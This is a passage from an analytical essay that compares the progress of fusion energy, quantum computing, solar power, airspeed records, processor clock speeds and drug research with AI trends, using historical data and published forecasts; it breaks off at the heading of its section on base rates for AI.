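NIF's gain doubled about nine times between 2013 and 2025, or once every 1.3 years. The growth was uneven. Between February and August 2021, the fusion energy rose almost eightfold with the same laser energy, because the helium produced by the fusion reactions had begun to heat the fuel fast enough to speed them up. The later increases also came from nearly the same laser energy, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) describes them as higher yields from existing tools. The laboratory does not appear to have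 announced a gain above 4.13.

JET's last campaigns aimed at longer pulses and at rehearsing for ITER. Its 2023 run had a lower gain, 0.37, but released 69 megajoules (MJ), the most fusion energy any experiment had produced.

Scientific gain does not count the electricity that the lasers or heaters draw. In December 2022, NIF released 3.1 MJ of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser light, but the laser system drew 300 to 400 MJ of electricity (Kritcher, 2023, *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*). The best shot, in April 2025, released 8.6 MJ. A power station that turned 40% of that energy into electricity would have generated 3.4 MJ, about 1% of what the lasers draw.

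Wurzel and Hsu give a formula for a complete plant:

electricity sold / electricity fed back = 0.4·e·(Q + 1) − 1

Here Q is the scientific gain, 0.4 is the efficiency of the generators, and e is the share of the electricity fed back into the machine that reaches the fuel as heating or laser light. When the result is zero, the plant generates just enough electricity to run itself, with none left to sell. A magnetic machine with an e of 0.7 needs a gain of 2.6 to reach this point. Lasers good enough for a power plant might have an e of 0.1, which raises the required gain to 24. With NIF's own lasers, whose e is below 0.01, it would be around 400.

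A plant also has to sell enough electricity to pay for itself. To sell three times as much as it uses to run itself, it needs a gain of about 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers. A laser plant would also have to keep firing five times a second to produce 1,000 megawatts of heat, assuming each shot delivered 2 MJ of light and had a gain of 100. From December 2022 to April 2025, NIF had only eight shots with a gain above 1.

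The estimated energy threshold for laser fusion also rose as researchers approached it. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the physicist who proposed the method about sixty years ago expected it to need 1,000 joules of laser energy. It took two million joules, or 11 more doublings.

### Why the tokamak record stopped

In Wurzel and Hsu's data, eight different tokamaks held the record between 1969 and 1995, a new one every three or four years. They project that SPARC will beat the 1995 record in 2027 and that ITER will do so in 2039. The gap between records will be at least 32 years, too long for the frequent testing that Turchi thinks made electric propulsion succeed.

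The gap is partly due to scale. Bigger plasmas hold their heat for longer, but bigger machines cost more and take longer to build, so governments funded ITER jointly. The European Union is responsible for nearly half of the project, according to Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026). So much of the field depends on ITER that a delay to it holds up the whole field. The projected dates for both ITER and SPARC have slipped since Wurzel and Hsu's first compilation, and ITER's is now 44 years after TFTR's record.

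People in the field often blame fusion's delays on a lack of money. Private investment has now jumped by $4.5 billion (Banks, 2026, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*). Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company building SPARC, raised another $1 billion in July (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). Funding probably explains much of the delay, but new money takes years to improve results because the machines have to be built first. Most of the private companies had also chosen designs that they expected to be cheaper or easier to sell than tokamaks, but that had lower triple products.

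Another explanation is that the work has moved from plasma physics to engineering. A power plant has to make its own tritium and run reliably, and the American Nuclear Society's *Fusion energy* calls for new supply chains for superconductors and specialised materials. Progress on these would leave the triple product unchanged, so a flat record understates what the field has achieved. I find this less convincing as a reason for the stall itself, since the plasma problem was unsolved and TFTR was still about a factor of six short of what a power plant needs.

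The lack of bigger or more powerful tokamaks is therefore the best explanation. But nobody can be sure that such machines will perform as projected until one runs.

SPARC will be the first real test of what caused fusion's long plateau. It should hold its plasma for only 0.77 seconds, about a fifth as long as ITER, but at four times the density, which gives a triple product of about 6 × 10²¹. In August 2026 its builder said it was confident that SPARC would be the next machine to exceed a gain of 1 (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). The company was still building it in late November (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *Fusion’s 40-year heat puzzle faces a test in Massachusetts*). It is still unclear how much heating SPARC will need to enter the state, discovered in 1982, in which a plasma suddenly starts to hold its heat much better. If SPARC comes close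 to its projected triple product, the plateau was mostly a failure to build, whereas a large shortfall would point to the physics.

### How far costs may fall

Even a working fusion plant has to compete on price. The usual measure of how fast a technology gets cheaper is the experience rate, the percentage by which costs fall each time total installed capacity doubles. Forecasts for fusion had assumed 8–20%. *Nuclear energy*, a 2026 study by Tang, Noll and colleagues in *Nature Energy*, estimates only 2–8% for magnetic and laser designs, because the plants are large, extremely complex and partly customised for each site.

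| Experience rate | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Plants needed, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 17 billion |
| 8% | 8.3 | about 320 |
| 20% | 3.1 | about 9 |

If the cost of fusion fell by only 2% with each doubling of capacity, it would in practice never halve. Live in the Future's *Fusion Power Needs 34 Capacity Doublings to Halve Its Cost* points out that solar panels took three doublings. The relation between cost and capacity is a power law, like the scaling laws for language models, and its exponent of 0.03 to 0.12 is in the same range as the 0.05 that OpenAI found for loss. AI progressed despite its small exponent because developers could multiply their compute every year, whereas a fusion industry would have to multiply the number of its power stations.

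Nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, so Tang and colleagues had to infer these rates from technologies with similar features. They allow that other designs could do better, and a smaller, mass-produced plant might. But their estimate seems a safer guide than the older range, whose upper end depends on fusion plants behaving like much simpler products.

About 70% of fusion companies expect commercial fusion electricity by the 2030s, according to Banks. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to start a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia in the early 2030s, according to the American Nuclear Society.

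### Which curve fits fusion

| Measure | Period | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Tokamak triple product | 1969–1978 | Exponential, doubling in about 0.9 years |
| Tokamak triple product | 1978–1995 | Growing, but with a lengthening doubling time |
| Tokamak triple product | Since 1995 | No growth in the record |
| NIF's scientific gain | 2013–2025 | Roughly exponential, with a jump in 2021 |
| Electricity sold | All years | Zero |

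"Slower than linear" describes only the tokamak record since 1995. Over the whole period, the triple product looks more like a sigmoid, although its plateau may be temporary. If SPARC reaches its projected value in 2027, the record will have doubled about 18 times in 58 years, or once every 3.2 years on average.

Fusion's history therefore shows the risk of extrapolation better than it shows steady, slow progress. In 1995 the triple product was less than three doublings short of what a power plant needs. A forecaster who extrapolated the average pace since 1969 would have expected a tokamak to reach that level by about 2000. Extrapolating the pace of only the previous few years would have given a date of about 2019, which was also too early.

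Fusion's slowdown was visible in the data before growth stopped, as the doubling time lengthened from about one year to nine. METR's doubling time for AI has so far shortened or stayed about the same. This offers limited reassurance, because fusion's final halt came when nobody finished a more powerful machine, which is hard to foresee from a trend line.

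## How fast quantum computing has progressed

Much of the progress in fusion can be measured with one number, the triple product, but quantum computing needs at least two, because a useful machine must have many qubits with very low error rates. Theorists have also kept lowering their estimates of how large a useful machine has to be, so the gap between existing machines and a useful one has narrowed even in years when the machines barely grew.

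### Errors and the threshold

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical system, such as a superconducting circuit or a single atom, that can be in either of two such states or a combination of both. Fully describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, which is why even a hundred of them are hard to simulate on an ordinary computer.

Quantum programs consist of gates, which are operations on one or two qubits that often fail. *How to Build a Quantum Supercomputer* (Mohseni, Scherer and colleagues, 2024) calculates that 50 qubits with an error rate of 1% can run only about two layers of gates before an error occurs.

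The usual test of a useful quantum computer is whether it could break RSA-2048, a common encryption standard that is safe as long as nobody can factor a certain 2,048-bit number. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors such numbers quickly. The version in Gidney (2025), *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, uses 6.5 billion gates of the most resource-intensive kind. Physical qubits are far too unreliable to run that many gates, so the computer has to correct errors as it runs.

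Quantum error correction spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones rather than keeping spare copies, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. It repeatedly checks whether small groups of qubits are still consistent with each other, without measuring the stored information itself. An ordinary computer then works out which errors most likely caused the failed checks. In the best-studied method, the surface code, a code's size is measured by its distance d, and a code of distance d can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors at once.

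Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, give an approximate formula for the result:

p_L ≈ √10 · p · (p / p_th)^((d − 1)/2)

Here p_L is the error rate of the logical qubit, p is the error rate of the physical gates and p_th is the threshold, about 1%. If p is above the threshold, the fraction is greater than 1 and a larger code raises the logical error rate, because the extra qubits add more errors than they help to correct. If p is below the threshold, each increase of d by 2 divides the logical error rate by p_th/p.

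Suppose a long calculation needs a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, Gidney's target. With a physical error rate of 0.1%, √10 · p is about 0.003, so the code has to reduce it by a factor of about 3 × 10¹². Each increase of 2 in the distance d reduces it by a factor of 10, so 13 increases are enough, taking d from 1 to 27. A surface code of distance d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits (Webster, Berent and colleagues, *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026).

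| Physical error rate | Reduction per step | Distance needed | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 times | 89 | 15,841 |
| 0.1% | 10 times | 27 | 1,457 |
| 0.01% | 100 times | 13 | 337 |

Gidney's more detailed model gives 1,352 physical qubits at 0.1%, close to the figure in the table.

Below the error-correction threshold, returns are the opposite of logarithmic. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, increasing the code distance from 27 to 29 takes 15% more qubits and makes the logical qubit ten times more reliable. By comparison, OpenAI's scaling exponent for language models implies that ten times as much compute cuts the loss by only 11%.

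### Why qubit counts mislead

A thousand separate pairs of qubits would contain 2,000 qubits, but no pair could work with any other. Sevilla and Riedel use a similar example to show that qubits have to be connected before a count means anything. They have to be accurate too, so Sevilla and Riedel combine the number of qubits N with the error rate in a single index:

index = N / [4 · log(√10 · p / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(p_th / p) + 1]²

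The denominator is the number of physical qubits needed for one logical qubit with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁸. This target is stricter than Gidney's, and the layout is less compact. One logical qubit takes about 4,000 physical qubits if their error rate is 0.1%, and about 47,000 if it is 0.5%. A machine with 100 physical qubits at 0.1% therefore scores 0.025, slightly more than one with 1,000 at 0.5%.

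The index leaves out speed. According to Mohseni and colleagues, a gate between superconducting qubits takes 50 nanoseconds or less, whereas machines that use atoms or ions typically need about 100 microseconds per step. A calculation that takes a week at 50 nanoseconds per step would take about 38 years at 100 microseconds. They also point out that researchers often report the quality of their best qubits, although a large calculation depends on the worst ones.

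Counts of logical qubits can be just as misleading. In September 2026 the company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but it used a distance-2 code, which can detect an error but not correct it (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*).

Estimates differ even on the size of today's machines. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) gives a range of hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives at most a few hundred for the most advanced processors.

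### How fast the machines have grown

In 2018 Martonosi and Roetteler found no consensus on whether a "Moore's Law for Quantum" would emerge. Some forecasters assumed it would. For example, *Quantum attacks on Bitcoin, and how to protect against them* (2017) assumed the number of qubits would double every 10 months in its optimistic case and every 20 months in its cautious one.

Mohseni and colleagues compare this kind of expectation with three superconducting chips from the same line of research at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Google. They chose chips of fairly consistent quality, speed and connectivity. The chips had 9 qubits in 2014, 53 in 2019 and 105 in 2024. If the number had doubled every 20 months after 2019, it would have reached about 420 by 2024, or about 3,400 if it had doubled every 10 months.

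The doubling time lengthened from about two years to about five. The chips gained 44 qubits in the first five years and 52 in the next five, so growth was closer to linear than to exponential. Three points can't establish either curve, and Mohseni and colleagues don't fit one. Industry leaders had projected a million qubits by the end of the decade, which would take 13 doublings from 105 in about six years. Mohseni and colleagues think the goal could slip by several decades at the current pace. They find that growth still falls short when they include other superconducting chips with more qubits.

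Recalibration and wiring are two practical reasons to expect further difficulty. A processor with 100 qubits needs a full recalibration about once a day, and each one can take two hours. A processor with 1,000 qubits would need recalibrating almost constantly. A refrigerator for 150 qubits costs about $5 million, including $4 million for wiring.

Quantum computers made of neutral atoms, which lasers hold in place, have done better. In *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation*, Menssen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted exponentials to the best results over time. The number of qubits grew by about 80% a year, doubling every 14 months, while the gate error rate fell by about 40% a year, halving every 16 months. They call the estimates coarse, partly because the largest arrays usually don't have the most accurate gates. No machine built so far therefore matches both trends.

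### Neven's law

In 2019 Hartmut Neven, the head of Google's quantum laboratory, proposed that quantum computers were gaining on ordinary ones at a doubly exponential rate. The argument is that simulating n qubits directly requires storing about 2ⁿ numbers, so if n grows exponentially, 2ⁿ grows doubly exponentially.

Google's own comparisons seem to show very rapid progress. In 2019 it said that its 53-qubit chip had taken 200 seconds to do a task that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. In 2024 it said that its 105-qubit chip had taken five minutes to do one that would take a supercomputer 10²⁵ years. The estimated supercomputer time had doubled about 70 times in five years.

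But two points fit a single exponential as well as a double one, and the first point is disputed. IBM estimated that a supercomputer could do the 2019 task in 2.5 days, over a million times faster than Google's estimate. The law also holds only if the number of usable qubits, n, grows exponentially. If Google adds about ten a year, as it has since 2014, 2ⁿ grows only exponentially.

The unit is an even bigger problem, because researchers chose these tasks to be as easy as possible for a quantum computer and as hard as possible for an ordinary one. On many practical problems the advantage is much smaller. Mohseni and colleagues, for example, expect at most a quadratic speed-up in general optimisation, which the extra computation needed for error correction could easily cancel. Neven's law is therefore a poor guide to how useful quantum computers are, even if it describes how hard they are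 to simulate.

### Error correction that improves with size

The best hardware progress since 2024 has been in error correction. Google's 105-qubit chip was the first to show convincingly that a larger surface code protects a qubit better. Each increase in the code's distance, from 3 to 5 and then to 7, roughly halved the logical error rate. By the formula for logical error rates, this corresponds to a physical error rate of about half the threshold, while the estimates for breaking RSA-2048 assume about a tenth of the threshold.

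Other kinds of hardware have followed. Menssen and colleagues report the first error correction below the threshold in neutral atoms. Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company Atom Computing also cut logical error rates by adding physical qubits.

Quantinuum, which uses charged atoms, has gone further. *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that each step in code size on the company's Helios processor cut logical errors about 12-fold on average. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) gives the resulting failure rate as 0.0005%, the lowest so far. Gidney's target of 10⁻¹⁵ is five billion times lower, but nine more 12-fold steps would reach it. This estimate is rough because the two rates may count errors over different periods and the factor of 12 may not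 hold for larger codes. Ivezic thinks speed is now the main constraint on Helios.

In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced that they had used logical circuits for a computation beyond the leading methods of classical simulation (IBM, 2026). Such results have yet to bring practical value. Mohseni and colleagues, in a review revised in September 2026, still describe speed-ups over supercomputers only on carefully crafted problems. Because quantum computing has no product to sell, it has not entered the "virtuous cycle" that paid for better conventional computer chips.

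### The falling cost of breaking RSA-2048

In 2012 researchers thought that breaking RSA-2048 would take a billion physical qubits, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lowered the estimate to 20 million, and Gidney lowered it to under a million in 2025. All three estimates assume the same kind of hardware, with an error rate of 0.1%, so better methods alone halved the estimated number of qubits about every 16 months.

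Gidney reduced the number of physical qubits mainly by using approximate arithmetic, which needs about 1,400 logical qubits instead of more than 6,000, and by packing idle logical qubits three times as densely. Gidney saw no way to reduce the number by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about the hardware. Nine months later, Webster and colleagues changed those assumptions by allowing connections between qubits that aren't neighbours, which makes it possible to store many logical qubits in one block. Their method needs fewer than 100,000 physical qubits.

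The last column of the table multiplies the number of qubits by the running time.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million |
| May 2025 | 0.9 million | 5 days | 4.5 million |
| February 2026 | 0.1 million | about a month | 3 million |
| October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 71,000 |

Between 2019 and February 2026, the number of qubits required fell 200-fold, but qubit-days only roughly halved. Most of the improvement came from using a smaller machine for longer. This is still valuable because a machine that takes a month is far more feasible than one with 20 million qubits, but it doesn't make the task 200 times easier.

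*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the October figure. Most of the researchers work for Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits. These qubits suppress one of the two main kinds of error by design, so the error-correcting code only has to correct the other. The estimate assumes a qubit can go about 100 years without an error of the suppressed kind, far longer than anyone has measured. If a qubit can go only an hour without one, the estimate roughly doubles to 45,000 qubits.

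Slow hardware is another obstacle. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* gives the lowest qubit count of all, but even with 26,000 atoms, breaking RSA-2048 would take 10 to 100 times longer than "a few days". Webster and colleagues estimate that a machine with a cycle a thousand times slower than the standard assumption would need 9.5 million qubits, at an error rate of 0.1%, to finish in a month. Manufacturing also produces defective qubits, but Gidney's estimate assumes there are none, as Ivezic (2026) notes in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*.

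### The 2020 forecast and the curves so far

Using records for superconducting qubits up to 2020, Sevilla and Riedel fitted one exponential to the number of qubits and another to the error rate, then combined the two in their index. One unit of the index represents a proof of concept for error-corrected computing, and breaking RSA-2048 would take 4,100 units.

| Milestone | 5% chance by | Median | 95% chance by |
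|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | early 2026 | early 2030 | early 2033 |
| 4,100 units | mid-2039 | early 2050 | mid-2058 |

They considered the model optimistic because it assumed exponential progress would continue. It was still more pessimistic than half the experts in a 2019 survey, who thought a quantum computer would probably be able to break RSA-2048 by 2035.

So far the hardware seems to be behind the median forecast. The record was 0.0063 units in 2019, and steady exponential growth to one unit in early 2030 would have brought it to about 0.08 by the end of 2024. Google's 105-qubit chip would score less than 0.03 even if its error rate were 0.1%, slightly better than it achieves. Experimenters have shown that error correction works on hardware that scores below one unit, because a demonstration doesn't need a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁸.

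The model kept the requirement fixed, but it has fallen sharply. Gidney's 2025 machine corresponds to about 230 units, and that of Webster and colleagues to about 25. In the median forecast, the index doubles about every 20 months after 2030, so it would reach 25 units around 2038 and 230 around 2043, instead of 4,100 in 2050. The forecasters probably overestimated progress in the machines and underestimated progress in the algorithms.

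Progress in quantum computing follows different curves depending on the hardware and the measure. The superconducting chips that Mohseni and colleagues track have grown almost linearly. Neutral-atom machines have improved exponentially in size and accuracy, and the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen exponentially. Commercially useful output is still close to zero, so the field can look stalled to customers even while the gap between existing hardware and the hardware required is narrowing.

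How long the gap will last depends heavily on how fast the hardware runs. If the number of qubits grows 1.8-fold a year, a neutral-atom machine with 500 qubits would reach 100,000 in about nine years, but reaching the 9.5 million that slow hardware may need would take about 17 years. Menssen and colleagues expect useful machines within a decade if the trends continue, but warn that gate errors may fall more slowly once they are well below the threshold.

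## Technologies that kept improving exponentially and technologies that stalled

Fusion and quantum computing are a biased sample of technologies, since people choose them for comparison with AI because both are late. Several research groups have collected cost records for dozens of more ordinary technologies. Most of these technologies' costs fell exponentially, often for decades, but the collections leave out many technologies that stalled or failed early.

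### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, started as an observation by Gordon Moore. Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, points out that it was never a law of physics, though it held for about five decades. A single transistor cost a dollar in 1960, and a chip with a billion of them now costs less than three dollars.

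Researchers also use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year, even a small one. The cost after t years is the starting cost · e^(μt), where μ is negative if the technology is getting cheaper.

Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright studied aircraft production and found that unit cost fell by a fixed share each time cumulative production, the total number built so far, doubled:

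cost = a · x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, and a and w are constants. For solar modules w is about 0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 23%. This percentage is called the experience rate. Tang and colleagues estimate that it is only 2–8% for fusion.

Moore's law implies that costs fall as time passes, whatever manufacturers do, while Wright's law implies that they fall because manufacturers learn from making more.

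### Forecasting 53 technologies from their own past

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) examined data on 62 technologies. Computer hardware improved unusually fast, but products as ordinary as beer also improved exponentially, with a longer doubling time. They therefore disagree with Bill Gates, whom they quote as saying that exponential improvement is rare and that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model".

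Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how reliably such trends could have predicted later costs. Of 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. From every possible past year, they forecast each technology's cost up to 20 years ahead, using only the six most recent years of data available at that point. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

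Their model is a random walk with drift:

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + n

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. If a shortage of materials makes a product 20% dearer this year, the model doesn't expect the price to return to its old trend line. It expects the usual percentage falls to resume from the higher price. Shocks therefore accumulate, and a forecast made from m yearly changes gets less certain with every year τ that it looks ahead:

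expected squared error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from errors in estimating the drift. The second term is larger when the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

The actual forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this. They also found some evidence that technologies improved slightly more slowly than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead.

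Their forecast for solar modules is very uncertain, even though module costs are a well-known exponential with more than three decades of data. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and 33 yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. Continuing that trend for 17 years gives 0.82 · e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 in 2030. The simple formula gives a squared error of 0.58, which the correction for runs raises to 1.07. The 95% range is then about $0.02 to $1.13, so the top is almost 60 times the bottom, and there is a 5% chance that modules in 2030 would be no cheaper than in 2013.

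### Solar, coal and nuclear power

Exponential improvement is common but not universal, even within one industry. In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, halving about every five years.

The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Farmer and Lafond found that the prices of oil, gas and more than a hundred minerals are similarly flat. Better power stations can't make coal power much cheaper, because a typical plant already turns about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Raising that to two thirds would be a major achievement, but it would only halve the fuel needed per unit of electricity, which matches about seven and a half years of ordinary progress in solar modules.

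US nuclear power became two or three times more expensive. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, the year of the $256 solar price, so the two technologies were new at about the same time. Anyone choosing between them then would have had good reason to choose nuclear, which turned out to be the wrong choice. Later, expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

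### Whether time or production drives the trend

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas for predicting costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports much the same result for 51 technologies. When one law predicted too low a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but the researchers calculated its forecasts using the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have.

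Moore's law and Wright's law agree because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate r, costs under Wright's law fall at the constant rate w·r, as they do under Moore's law. For solar modules w is 0.380 and r is 0.318, which gives a fall of 0.121 a year in the logarithm of cost, the same as the rate Lafond and colleagues measured. Fluctuations in production could help distinguish the laws, but adding up production over many years smooths them out. If annual production grows by about 10% a year and its growth rate varies by 10 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about two percentage points.

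Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth slows. If cumulative solar production grew half as fast, costs would fall half as fast under Wright's law and at the old rate under Moore's. Whether AI progress would also slow if computing power grew more slowly is a similar question. There are few historical cases to settle it, because production seldom fell in the technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied.

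The evidence supports both laws to some extent. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) reports that Lafond and other researchers studied the cost of military products during the Second World War and found that growing production and the passage of time contributed about equally to the savings. This suggests that a technology can keep improving, but more slowly, after its production stops growing. Tadepalli's estimate for AI splits the credit similarly between algorithms and training compute, but that may be a coincidence, since algorithmic progress isn't the same as the passage of time.

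### How fast most technologies improve

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57% a year and the cost of transistors by 39%. The cost of most chemicals fell by between 5% and 10% a year, and the cost of Japanese beer by 3%.

Singh and colleagues made the broadest survey of improvement rates. They divided 97% of US patents into 1,757 fields of technology. That was far too many to measure directly, so they estimated each field's rate from how central its patents are in the citation network. Among 30 technologies with known rates, those with more central patents had improved faster.

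The average technology field improves by an estimated 19% a year, and 83% of fields improve by less than 25%. Only 201 fields improve faster than integrated circuits, which improve by 36.5% a year, and all of the 20 fastest involve software. The number of patents in a field, a rough indicator of research effort, explains only about 2% of the differences in improvement rates. Software fields usually improve fastest, so a steep trend is less surprising in AI than it would be in batteries or engines.

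Singh and colleagues also argue that S-curves tend to disappear over the long run. In the disk-drive industry, for example, Clayton Christensen found that component performance levelled off at particular firms rather than across the industry. But the survey can't support this argument, because its formula gives every field a single, always positive rate of improvement. A field that stopped improving in 1995 would still appear to be growing exponentially.

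### The airspeed record

Aviation advanced through successive S-curves, but progress eventually stalled. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record as passing through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by an average of 26 km/h a year until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, made 19 years' worth of progress in one flight. The average rate then rose to 208 km/h a year. On 28 July 1976, a US Air Force SR-71 reached 3,530 km/h, only 6% faster than the previous record, and no crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines has officially beaten it since.

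Both physics and economics contributed to the stall in aircraft speed. Astral Codex Ten puts the limit of the last generation of engines at about 3,500 km/h and says that nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a better one. Rockets go much faster, but they never became an ordinary way to travel, and today's airliners are no faster than those of the 1960s. Lockheed Martin has proposed a faster successor to the SR-71, but no test flight had been confirmed as of 2025.

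The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects technology as a whole to keep improving even as individual technologies stall. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes his "cascade of S-curves", in which each technology levels off and a steeper one takes over. Transatlantic travel partly fits this pattern. AI Impacts counts at least seven sudden jumps in the speed of the fastest crossing, and the first non-stop flight was worth more than a century of earlier progress. But the airspeed record shows that a new technology takes over only if someone is willing to pay for it. The record also grew fastest in the two decades before it stopped, so recent acceleration doesn't guarantee further progress.

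### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 200 megahertz in 1995 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. Twenty years later the fastest desktop chips peaked at only about 6 gigahertz.

Chip speeds stalled because of heat. While transistors were shrinking, engineers could also lower their voltage, so chips could run faster without getting much hotter. In the early 2000s the voltage could hardly go any lower, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. Any further increase in speed then produced more heat than a cooling system could remove.

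Total computing power kept growing because manufacturers put several processors on each chip and made graphics chips with thousands of small ones. These designs are useful only for work that can be split into many parts, such as training a neural network. The growth in AI's training compute therefore depends on parallel processing, which took over after an earlier technology had stalled.

Growth in transistor density has since slowed as well. Kressel reports that the industry expects density to double over the next ten years instead of every two, and that the smallest transistors now cost more to make than the previous generation. Stacking circuits in layers and placing memory closer to processors still improve performance, but the chip factories cost more than $10 billion each. Kressel also says there is no reliable general measure of progress in computing, so whether exponential improvement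 has ended depends on which part of the computer one measures.

### Nuclear power stations

Nuclear power became more expensive because of regulation and economics rather than physics, since the reactors worked. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer raised its price. Stricter safety rules also forced builders to change designs during construction. Utilities built very large plants one at a time, and each year of delay added interest to the loans. People still dispute how much of the increase was due to regulation.

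Other technologies, such as solar power, reduced the cost of electricity instead. The British government agreed to pay about $0.14 per kilowatt-hour for power from its planned nuclear reactor at Hinkley Point. In 2014, Dubai accepted a solar developer's offer of $0.06. This comparison favours solar because it ignores the cost of storage and backup for hours without sun, but solar is also cheaper because factories make millions of solar modules.

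### New drugs per research dollar

Drug research is the clearest case of exponential decline. The OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. The number halved about every nine years, even as DNA sequencing, chemical screening and computing became vastly cheaper. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

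A common explanation for the decline in drug research productivity is that the easy discoveries came first. *When Quality Beats Quantity* argues that this may underestimate how hard the early discoveries were. The explanation would also be circular if the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that research has become less productive.

The OECD essay puts more weight on economics. When a patent expires, the drug becomes much cheaper but works just as well, so a new drug for the same disease has to beat a good, cheap one. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% today. Companies therefore turned to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which animal and laboratory tests poorly predict what will help patients. Faster screening helps little if the tests pick the wrong drugs. Ethics and regulation also ended some productive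 methods, including the less restricted experiments on patients in the 1950s and 1960s.

The decline stopped around 2010, partly because genetics made it easier to find drugs for rare diseases. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) nevertheless concludes that a sustained turnaround "remains elusive", and puts the cost of each new drug above $3.5 billion. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* calculates that the return on research reached 7.0% in 2025, but would have been only 2.9% without the new weight-loss and diabetes drugs.

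As with AI, the trend depends on what is measured. The number of drugs approved each year stayed at about 20 to 30 until 2010 and has since roughly doubled, because companies spent more on each drug. Singh and colleagues estimate from patents that pharmaceuticals improve by 7% a year.

| Measure | Stall or decline | Main causes | Broader measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record | Since 1976 | Physics, then economics | Passenger travel got no faster |
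| Processor clock speed | Since about 2005 | Physics | Parallel chips kept computing power growing |
| Cost of US nuclear power | Rose two- or threefold | Regulation and economics | Solar power became much cheaper |
| Drugs per research dollar | Fell 1950–2010 | Economics, poor laboratory tests, regulation | Higher spending kept up the number of new drugs |

### What base rate this gives for AI

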